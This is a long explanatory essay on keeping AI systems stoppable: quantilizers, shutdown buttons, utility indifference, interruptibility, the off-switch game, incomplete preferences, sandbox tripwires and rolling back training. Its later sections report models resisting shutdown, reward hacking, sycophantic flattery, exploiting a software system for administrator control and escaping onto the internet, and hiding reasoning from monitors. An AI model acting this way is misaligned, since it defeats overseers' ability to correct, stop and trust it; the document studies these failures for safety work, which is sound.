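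Death is only one way to prevent a button press. The battery might fail, or the user might see a stranger in their mother's coat and believe their mother is safe. An owner of a real agent has the same problem if the agent scores well whenever nobody raises an alarm, because it will also score well whenever the monitoring breaks. If a monitor sends nothing, the owner should treat that as an alarm.

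### Weak optimisers and quantilizers

Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay replied that the pump might be fairly safe because it isn't trying to subvert its instructions. They argued that if it leaves ordinary probabilities alone except to rule out failures, it should usually find an ordinary solution, and that future AI systems will be dangerous only if they optimise too hard.

The figures support this reply as long as the weighting is weak. Weak optimisation and a stop button also seem to work well together. When the user capped the reward for distance in the earlier example, the mother fell from a window in 90% of the surviving futures. The Regret Button would remove most of those futures, because the user can still press it after a fall. If the user failed to press it after only one fall in 100, the chance of a rescue would rise from 9% to about 91%.

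But the user in the story did weight distance. A weak pump is also safe only if the ordinary probabilities it starts from are sensible, which other commenters doubted. If physics has almost settled what will happen in the next five minutes, any rescue may be extremely improbable, and the pump might more easily satisfy the wish through a fault in its own sensors. Anyone who builds a weak optimiser therefore has to choose its starting probabilities.

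A *quantilizer* makes this choice explicit. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group Yudkowsky co-founded. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top share q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

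This limits the harm even if the score is badly wrong. A quantilizer spreads its choices over a share q of the base distribution, so it can't choose any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If the action a has base probability γ(a) and a cost c(a) that is never negative, then

expected cost = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a)

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore costs at most 10 times as much, on average, as acting from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The owner doesn't need to know what the costs are.

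The mother's three ways out of the building show how much the outcome depends on q. An explosion would take her farthest, a rescue less far and a fall the least far. Ordinarily, the chance of an explosion is 1 in 10,000, of a rescue 1 in 1,000 and of a fall 1 in 100, and otherwise she stays inside.

| Share q | Explosion | Rescue | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
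| Top 0.01% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The best setting gives a 90% chance of a rescue, but a user who made the search ten times more selective would certainly get the explosion. Nobody could identify the best setting in advance without knowing how common each outcome was.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the more general criticism that a quantilizer becomes more powerful than its base distribution only to the extent that it becomes more dangerous. It also argues that quantilizing takes a lot of computing for the advantage it brings. To approximate a 0.001-quantilizer, for example, an owner might have to generate 1,000 plans and keep the best one.

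The bound also applies to only one decision at a time. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and one reason to expect this is that the bounds multiply. If a machine makes five decisions in a row, each from the top 10%, a harmful sequence can become 10⁵, or 100,000, times more likely than under the base distribution. This is the same weighting that defeated the Regret Button. An owner could apply the limit to whole plans, but would then need a trustworthy distribution over them.

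*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where such trusted heaps come from. Records of what people have done are an obvious source, but they contain little about tasks nobody has attempted. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply on the newsletter of the research group Forethought. An owner can still apply the principle by having an agent choose among a few plans that people commonly use, instead of searching thousands for the highest score.

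### The "Accept Outcome" button

Another remedy is to reverse the button. The LessWrong user quinesie suggested a second version of the pump that resets the universe unless somebody presses "Accept Outcome" within a set time. If the beam kills the user, nobody accepts and the pump tries again. Like the expiring permissions in the previous section, this design makes stopping the default.

Other users objected that this selects for any outcome in which the button is pressed, even a bad one. The building might collapse on the user, with a brick landing on the button. Suppose this happens in one in 100 of the explosions that kill the user, so its ordinary chance is 1 in 100 million. The 100,000-fold weighting then makes it exactly as likely as a safe rescue. The new button has improved the odds of a rescue from 1:100 to 1:1, but the user can lose that improvement by weighting distance a little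 more steeply.

A password would make accidental presses much rarer. The main danger would then be a user who presses for a bad reason, perhaps because they mistake a woman on the pavement for their mother. The most extreme objection is that an AI could turn everybody into idiots who are deliriously happy to press the button as often as they can.

In quinesie's version for AI, the machine shows a person the predicted result of a plan, as Bostrom's genie would, and acts only if the person accepts. Otherwise it looks for another plan. The worst failure, quinesie argued, would be a stream of silly proposals until somebody gave better instructions or turned the machine off. In quinesie's view, a machine motivated only to predict accurately would have no reason to manipulate the reviewers, and a random error that persuaded them would be too unlikely to worry about.

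Requiring the machine to ask first is a real improvement, and it deals well with the falling brick. But the machine can mislead a reviewer without any motive or random error. If it keeps proposing plans until one is approved, the approved plan may be one whose faults the reviewer can't see.

### Rollback with automatic retry

Software can reproduce this problem without a time machine. If an owner sets up an agent so that every alarm triggers a rollback and a new attempt, they have built a small Outcome Pump, which reruns the task until no alarm sounds.

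Suppose that each attempt is good 10% of the time, visibly bad 85% of the time and secretly bad 5% of the time, and that the alarm catches only the visible failures. A single attempt has a 5% chance of causing hidden harm. If the system retries until no alarm sounds, it must end with either a good result or a secretly bad one, and the chance of hidden harm is

5 / (10 + 5) = 33%

Retrying raises the chance of a good result from 10% to 67%, the same factor by which it raises the chance of hidden harm, so it may be worthwhile when the hidden harm would be minor. Limiting the number of attempts lowers both chances. With a limit of n attempts, the chance of hidden harm is 33% × (1 − 0.85ⁿ).

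The owner could instead halt after the first alarm and investigate. In the last row of the table, the owner finds and fixes the cause, so the second attempt is good 90% of the time, visibly bad 9% and secretly bad 1%. If that attempt also raises an alarm, the owner stops.

| Policy | Good result | Hidden harm | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| Up to three attempts | 26% | 13% | 61% |
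| Up to ten attempts | 54% | 27% | 20% |
| Retry until no alarm sounds | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Halt, fix the cause, try once more | 86.5% | 5.9% | 7.7% |

Most of the advantage comes from the repair. If the investigation finds nothing and the owner runs the machine again, the chance of hidden harm is 9.25%, as with any second attempt. A fix that only teaches the machine to avoid triggering the alarm could be worse than no fix, because it might turn visible failures into hidden ones.

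Retrying is most dangerous on tasks the machine can barely do. If only 1% of attempts were good and 5% were still harmful in ways the alarm missed, 83% of the results that got through would be harmful, so the owner's retries would mostly find gaps in the alarm.

An owner who wants to keep automatic retries can save one independent check for the end, and halt for a person if the result fails it. If that check catches 80% of the secretly bad results, only 9% of the results that pass it are harmful, down from 33%. This works only if a failure never triggers another retry, since retrying would start to select for bad results that the final check also misses. The owner should also count the rollbacks, because a success on the twentieth attempt is more suspect than one on the first.

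### Removing the motive to resist

The pump and the retry loop get past an alarm by selection, but an agent that plans ahead could do so deliberately. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

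An owner can try to keep the switch out of the machine's reach, for example by revoking credentials on a separate server. But in *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue that it is unwise to build a machine that has an incentive to resist shutdown, even if it lacks the means. They also don't trust penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because a penalty leaves the incentive in place and rewards the machine for finding some exotic method that the penalty doesn't cover. They suggest that this is like fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

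We don't know how strong a motive future machines will have to resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that this is weak evidence about what they would do in a catastrophe. Thorstad also points out that a machine may have several goals, including respect for human wishes, and that a catastrophe would harm most goals. These are good reasons not to treat resistance as inevitable, though an owner who can't inspect a machine's goals would still prefer a design that doesn't depend on them.

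Soares and colleagues set out what such a design should do. The machine should shut down when somebody presses the button, and should neither prevent a press nor cause one. Any helpers or successors it builds should obey the button too. If nobody presses the button, the machine should pursue its normal goal. No design so far meets all of these requirements in general.

### Utility indifference

Rewarding the machine for shutting down removes its incentive to interfere with the off button only if the reward equals what it expects to earn if it keeps running. Suppose that is 100 points. If shutting down earns 50, the machine gains by preventing people from pressing the button, and if shutting down earns 150, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of 100 works only until the machine's prospects change, for example when it wins a lottery.

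In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed a correction that makes a machine value two possible events equally. In his example, an AI has explosives attached to it and a person holds the detonator. If the AI values being blown up as much as succeeding, it has no reason to seize the detonator.

Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a shutdown button. Let U_N be the machine's score for its normal goal and U_S its score for shutting down properly. After an action a, the machine receives

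- U_N if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a) if somebody does

where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The correction f adds the score the machine would have expected without a button press and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Its expected score is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any score to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues proved that the machine also shuts down when somebody presses the button.

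But the machine won't put effort into keeping the button working either. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button would take slightly more work. It won't do that work, however heavily U_S penalises machinery that keeps running, because f cancels the penalty. Such an agent would have no reason to make its helpers stoppable in the previous section's database migration.

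The machine may also arrange to be shut down after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss will earn it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it watches the toss, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and f gives the machine the same 10 when the arm presses the button. The machine therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't change the odds of heads. A machine that couldn't reach its own button might threaten to do damage after every bad result, so that people would press the button.

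Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the problem with the coin, but that the neglect of helpers was harder to fix. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, later developed a version in which people can upload a new goal at any time and a balancing term compensates the machine for the change. Holtman tested it on a simulated car factory that scored 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. People would eventually replace this goal with one that penalised petrol cars, but the factory could spend resources on lobbying to delay the change. An agent without the balancing term lobbied, and the change never came if its lobbying was effective enough. The agent with the term never lobbied, however effective lobbying would have been.

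Holtman proved the design's main properties under stated conditions but listed failures that remain possible. The machine might dismantle the input terminal for spare parts, build helpers without a stop button, or fail to defend the terminal from attackers. Extra safeguards can reduce some of these risks, but an indifferent machine won't maintain its off switch unless something else gives it a reason to.

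### Safe interruptibility

A machine that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions even if nobody gave it a reason to plan against them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward for that trip. Going outside then earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather it fetched boxes.

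Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of as part of its surroundings. If π is the robot's own policy and π_INT the one it must follow during an interruption, it chooses action a in state s with probability

θ·I(s)·π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a|s)

Here I(s) ranges from 0, if the situation doesn't call for an interruption, to 1, if it does. θ is the chance that a called-for interruption takes effect. It starts below 1 so that the robot can still explore, and rises towards 1. The robot is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

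Some common learning methods already have this property. *Q-learning* estimates the value of an action as the reward r plus the value of the best action available next, r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where γ discounts later rewards. *Sarsa* instead uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. Suppose carrying a box is worth 1, going back inside is worth 0, and a person forces the robot inside half the time. Q-learning still uses 1 as the value of the next step, while Sarsa averages the two and gets 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

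*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) assumes that the owner has already written a correct reward, which the owner of a wish-granting machine can't count on. A robot with a faulty proxy would keep learning to pursue it, however often somebody interrupted the robot. The proof for Q-learning also requires that the robot can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible damage. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses the harder case of several machines learning together, where interrupting one changes what the others experience.

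A robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again may also prepare badly for interruptions. It has no reason to leave its work in a safe state, so the owner has to use π_INT to make stopping safe, for example by having the robot step back from a cliff edge before it stops.

### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about what people want might give a machine a reason to accept shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let a person decide. If U is the plan's unknown value to the person, and the person allows the plan only when U is positive, letting the person decide is worth

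E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This has the same form as the irreversibility effect from earlier, with the person supplying the information that makes it worth waiting.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person can tell whether the plan is good or bad, asking first is worth 8 on average, because the person stops only the bad plan. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable the off switch.

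The robot's reason to ask weakens if the person makes mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, asking is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot should act without asking when e exceeds one third. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, it should stop asking once the person is wrong more than about 2% of the time. The off switch is therefore least secure when the robot is confident, even if it is wrong.

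Conitzer adds that people must be willing to act on their judgement as well as able to form it, since they may be tempted to keep a useful machine running. Two years before the game appeared, Soares and colleagues raised the deeper objection that uncertainty helps only with questions the designers left open. Suppose people build a machine to maximise everybody's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and learn the answer from them, but still resist when they try to switch it off to stop it drugging them.

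Thorstad defends the general approach with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. A machine might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then take the request as strong evidence that continuing would be harmful. This is plausible if the machine already cares about human wishes. Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts catastrophic resistance must explain why a machine wouldn't care about them, but someone building a safeguard will still want to know what happens in that case.

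*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that shutdown commands also need strict priority over every other task. The machine would compare plans first by whether they obey the command and consider its other tasks only to break ties, so no amount of success at those tasks could justify disobedience. Soares and colleagues had already warned that a machine required to put obedience above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

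### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving the machine no preference about when it shuts down. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why this is harder than it sounds. Suppose a machine prefers earning $2 to earning $1 while it runs. If it were indifferent between being shut down and earning either amount, it would have to be indifferent between $1 and $2, which would make it useless for making money.

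Thornley's solution is to give machines *incomplete preferences*. For example, someone may have no preference between a career as an accountant and one as a clown, and still have none after the accountant's salary goes up by a dollar. Thornley wants machines to have preferences only between histories in which shutdown comes at the same time. He adds a rule called *Timestep Dominance*, under which the machine must prefer one option to another if its expected score is at least as high for every shutdown time and higher for at least one.

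In Thornley's example, blocking the button costs the machine a point but makes an early shutdown much less likely.

| Option | Score if shutdown comes early | Score if it comes late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

A machine that maximised its average score would block the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone earns one more point than blocking it, whether shutdown comes early or late, so a machine that follows Timestep Dominance doesn't block it.

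Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train such machines by reducing the reward when a machine repeatedly chooses histories of the same length. The machine learns to choose at random between long and short histories, but to do well in whichever it chooses. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger learning systems and language models. They also gave two language models an unfamiliar test, in which the models could give something up to influence when shutdown came. They report that the training reduced the average probability of doing so from 62% to 30% in a Qwen model and from 42% to 23% in a Llama model. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training, and on 1% or fewer afterwards.

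These results are encouraging for a new method, but a machine that tampers with its off switch 23% of the time does so too often to be acceptable. The training may also make machines less productive. Thorstad describes a small game that lasts two moves and yields one coin, or lasts five moves and yields two coins if the player presses a button. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets two coins, while a neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game yielded 100 coins, the neutral agent would average only 50.5.

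Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares a machine only with the best it could have done in a game of the same length. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. For some tasks the trade-off may be worthwhile, since an owner might happily accept a less persistent agent if it doesn't resist being switched off. It would be a poor trade-off for a machine that has to keep a hospital's power on.

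Incomplete preferences may also tend to become complete, a subtler problem known as *trammelling*. Suppose somebody would press the button half the time, regardless of how well the machine was doing. The machine could cause a press in cases where it would earn only $1, and prevent one in an equal number of cases where it would earn $2. The button would still be pressed half the time, so the machine would have shown no preference between running and stopping, but the owner would no longer control when the button was pressed.

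Thornley replies that Timestep Dominance prevents this. Tampering takes time and energy that the machine could use for its goal, so it already prefers not to tamper. Trammelling can fill gaps between preferences but can't reverse existing ones. The reply is convincing as long as tampering always takes resources away from the goal. It is weaker when disabling the button also helps with the task, as when an agent takes over a server that it needs for its work and that also runs the off switch.

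### Shutdown as the main goal

Conitzer proposes making shutdown the machine's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, had already proposed machines whose goal is to shut down, partly because such a machine would turn itself off instead of harming people if it learned to escape.

Conitzer's machine runs inside two nested, closed software environments called *sandboxes*. The outer one is as strong as its builders can make it, and the inner one is deliberately weak. A simple button between them shuts the machine down. While the machine can't reach the button, the best it can do is help its users. Once it becomes capable enough to worry them, it should be able to escape the inner sandbox and press the button.

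The builders must therefore make every dangerous ability a way out. If they fear that the machine might get unrestricted access to the internet, they can set up a public web page that triggers the shutdown when the machine visits it. If they fear manipulation, they can provide puzzles about what other people are thinking that are easier than manipulating a real person, and have the inner sandbox open when the machine solves them. Setting off these tripwires serves the machine's goal, so it has no reason to hide its abilities.

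Conitzer also sketches a proof. Let a list of scores describe a machine's abilities, and let c be any dangerous list. Suppose that:

1. some list a, lower than c in every ability, is already enough to escape the inner sandbox;
2. people test a machine whose abilities lie between a and c before they build anything stronger;
3. that machine escapes and presses the button at once;
4. people then stop building stronger machines.

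If all four assumptions hold for every dangerous list, nobody ever builds a dangerous machine. Conitzer presents them as strong assumptions and uses them to show what could go wrong. The builders may overlook a dangerous ability, or a new machine may be so much more capable than the last that nobody tests anything in between.

The goal is also hard to state. A machine that wants only to press the button might find a way to do so without shutting down, and then gather resources to press it repeatedly. A machine that wants only to stop existing might blow up the world, or first build other machines to make sure it stays off. Conitzer proposes that it aim to shut itself down by pressing the button, quickly and with little effect on anything else, but "little effect" is as hard to define here as in an abort condition. A machine that can't escape might also misbehave so that people switch it off.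 Soares and colleagues raised this worry about any machine that gains from shutdown, but Goldstein and Robinson consider it less serious.

People could also come to depend on a machine that works well for years and then reaches the button. But an owner can add this design to other safeguards. Even if the builders miss one dangerous ability, the machine may develop another that they did foresee, and shut down in time.

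The fourth assumption is perhaps the least realistic. When a valuable machine shuts itself down, its owner may strengthen the inner sandbox and restart it without finding out how it escaped. An owner who does this after every shutdown is running the retry loop on the machine itself, and will eventually get a version that stays on. That version may be harmless, or it may have dangerous abilities that nobody used to escape.

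## Halting and rolling back the training of a model

Training a model is itself a search, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model scores well on some measure. The program is optimising a proxy, so it may produce a model that nobody wanted. Most of the rollbacks described so far restored files and records, but a rollback in training restores the model itself. It removes everything the model learned after the checkpoint, including any bad habits, but the restored run contains no record of what went wrong. AgentRewind can give a restored agent a note about its mistake, but in training a developer has to change the data, the settings or the measure before continuing.

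### What a training checkpoint holds

At each step of training, the program gives the model a batch of examples, measures its error and calculates a *gradient*, which indicates how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then changes all the weights slightly. A developer needs more than the weights to resume a run exactly where it stopped.

The program's own working variables take up the most space. Adam, a very common training method, keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the weight's latest gradient, the program updates them at each step:

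m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

It then moves the weight by about η·m/√v, where η is the *learning rate*. Dividing by √v keeps the moves similar in size whether the gradients are large or small. If v is out of date, the moves may be too large until it catches up. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting batch sizes during training, gives this as the reason a model's error often jumps when the batch size increases.

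A checkpoint also records the run's position in the data, so that the run doesn't repeat some examples and skip others. Finally, it records the *random seeds*, which determine how the program shuffles the data and makes other random choices. A run can continue without the seeds, but a developer may then be unable to reproduce a fault.

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of six openly published models. The largest model's weights take up 758 gigabytes as published, and a checkpoint with the weights and both averages at four bytes each would take about 4.5 terabytes. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. Almost halfway through the main run, it changed the data mix and restarted from the weights alone, discarding the averages and raising the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. A partial restore can therefore work in training if the developer allows for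 what is missing.

### A sudden jump in the error

The easiest failure to catch is a *loss spike*, a sudden rise in the model's error, because the program already measures the error at every step. The damage is usually confined to the model, so a rollback can repair it completely.

PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google described in 2022, had about 20 spikes in its loss during training. According to *COPUS*, its builders went back each time to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. Altogether they repeated only about 2,000 steps.

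Skipping a batch makes sense if the batch caused the spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested this by skipping any batch with an unusually high error and restoring Adam's variables from one or two steps earlier. The spikes returned later, which suggests that the model and its variables were already unstable. But PaLM's builders went back about 100 steps, so the test is stronger evidence against very short rollbacks than against their method.

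*K2-Horizon* also suggests that short rollbacks can fail. Near step 199,555, the largest model's error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 failed again within a few steps. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but more spikes followed. The run then resumed more than forty times from step 200,500, and got through only after a rollback to step 200,000. The later checkpoints presumably already contained the instability before it showed up in the error, just as a nightly backup can contain unnoticed corruption.

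The team set no limit on these automatic retries, so that repeated failures at one step would draw an engineer's attention. A limit of five would have done so with less wasted computing. The largest model's main run needed 40 rollbacks to checkpoints earlier than the latest one. The longest discarded 4,217 steps, about 1% of the run.

Other developers often avoid rolling back. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a method that skips the affected update, returns the data to the run at a random later point, and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Mellum 2 traced two early spikes to repetitive passages, such as one symbol filling a whole example. They left the passages in and continued training because removing them from the prepared data was difficult.

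Brief spikes usually do little harm, but *Every FLOP Counts* warns that long ones can reduce a model's test results almost to the level of guessing. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an earlier model from the K2 Team, therefore limits rollbacks to long spikes that pass a set threshold. The monitor for K2-Horizon's largest model applies a similar rule. Every 30 minutes it checks recent errors, and it rolls the run back if the error exceeds 0.97 for ten steps in a row and 1.2 in at least one of them. A looser test, with limits of 0.95 and 0.99 over five steps, only notifies the staff.

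These limits suit only one range of errors. When the team changed the data, the ordinary error rose from 0.88 to 1.10, and it was still 1.01 after 50,000 steps. The looser test would have sounded almost constantly unless somebody raised its limits. To count spikes afterwards, the team used a measure that adjusts itself:

z = (y − M) / (1.4826 × MAD)

y is the current error, M is the median error over a recent window, and MAD is the median distance from M. A z above 5 counts as a spike. This measure needs less adjustment, but it would miss a model that was getting worse slowly, because M would rise along with the error.

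### The flipped sign

A spike is easy to catch because the number the developer is watching gets worse. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI had a run go wrong in a way that watching such a number would not have caught. They were training a language model to continue passages of text in a positive tone. People judged samples of its writing, and a second model learned to predict their judgements and supplied the reward. A penalty kept the writing close to ordinary language. The program was supposed to maximise r − β·D, where r is the reward, D is the distance from ordinary language and β is the strength of the penalty.

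*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The result is what one would expect if the program had maximised

−(r + β·D) = −r − β·D

The two flips cancel out for the penalty but not for the reward, so training favoured fluent text that people would hate. The people rating the text had been told to give sexually explicit writing very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

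A labeller could have seen the problem at once. An automatic halt based on the program's own score would have missed it, because that score was presumably rising, and a check for fluent language would have missed it too. The researchers suggested letting any labeller stop the run, much as Toyota's workers can stop the production line by pulling an Andon cord. A false alarm would delay training by only a few hours, since the run can resume from where it stopped.

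The cord works only if labellers recognise the fault. In the same paper's experiments on summarising articles, the model learned to copy whole sentences, and labellers strongly preferred its summaries to human-written ones. The researchers had wanted something better than copying, but nobody would have pulled the cord over it, and it isn't clear that anyone should have. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each of two collections, the copying model was accurate in 26 and 29 cases, while a model trained on human-written summaries copied less and was accurate in only 8 and 19.

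Some bugs are invisible to labellers, so to catch them somebody has to check what the reward program receives as well as what the model writes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the Mythos model's written reasoning to the reward program. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces such leaks to several misconfigurations and says the company tries to avoid them because they might teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

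### The GPT-4o rollback

Sometimes a fault becomes obvious only after a model's release. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the company began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that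 free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second account, OpenAI reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

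OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compared their ratings, preferences and usage, and they seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

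The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it used some of the same evidence as the training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them. The testers' warning was vague, but it didn't depend on those ratings, so it deserved more weight. OpenAI already had a working version in service, so it would have lost little by waiting another week to investigate.

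OpenAI said it would now let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the measurements looked good. Until then, the tests that could block a release had focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The company also planned to add tests for sycophancy, invite volunteers to try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

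The rollback itself went fairly well, because OpenAI still had the old version and controlled the servers that ran the model. But restoring the old version undid the whole update, which was also meant to improve the model's use of memory and more recent data. Users presumably lost those improvements along with the flattery.

### Reward hacking caught in training

Reward hacking in training is often cheating, such as copying a published answer when the task is to work it out. In the cases developers have described recently, people usually noticed it by reading what the models had done. Responses ranged from rolling back the training to continuing it.

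In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It was also adding needless disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits and changed the tasks so it wouldn't learn them again.

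OpenAI took a different course that summer, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), which cites a conference presentation. For more than two months, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software-management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. The company found out only when the system crashed in early July. It withdrew the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they escaped onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as mentioned in the first section.

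The repairs closed one route but didn't change the weights, so the models kept whatever they had learned from two months of successful hacking. Restoring the weights from the spring might have removed those habits, but OpenAI would have lost two months of training and would still have had to repair the flaws first.

How much a rollback is worth depends on how far the habit of cheating spreads. To test this, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its closed environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Qi, Wright and colleagues report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that the checkpoint they started from never made an unauthorised cyberattack. The difference between the two versions is good evidence that the extra training caused the change, and the comparison was possible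 only because somebody had kept the earlier version. A normal run contains far less cheating, and Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

Xiaomi kept training its MiMo models while trying to stop cheating from earning reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that downloaded published fixes for the bugs they were supposed to repair. Before the main run, the developers had another agent search the training tasks for ways to cheat, and they repaired the tasks until it found no more. During the run, an AI grader examined the agents' work and gave no reward for confirmed cheating. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, which could still be nearly 500 in a batch of about 25,000.

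The training program can still reinforce cheating that the grader misses. Suppose that cheating would always pass the tests, that the grader catches 90% of it, and that honest work succeeds 5% of the time. Cheating then earns a reward on 10% of attempts, twice as often as honest work. In general, it pays better when

h·(1 − d) > s

where h is the chance that cheating passes the tests, d is the chance that the grader catches it, and s is the chance that honest work succeeds. A grader is therefore least adequate on the hardest tasks. Rogero adds that when developers build a monitor of a model's reasoning into the reward, the model may learn to disguise its reasoning while it continues to cheat.

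Removing the opportunity avoids this problem. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that found finished solutions in a project's git history and in leftover copies of its code. The developers deleted these and protected the test files from changes. But they could only remove what they had found, and new opportunities may appear as a model becomes more capable. Rogero reports that when the developers of one Qwen model blocked certain commands, its agents tried to get the same information using other commands.

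Reading a few samples is unlikely to reveal rare cheating. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would shorten its task, and it succeeded in about 0.01%. Someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had a 39% chance of seeing even one attempt. Anthropic also held an early version back from most internal use for 24 hours of safety tests. The tests did not reveal the most worrying behaviour, which appeared later when staff used the model under monitoring.

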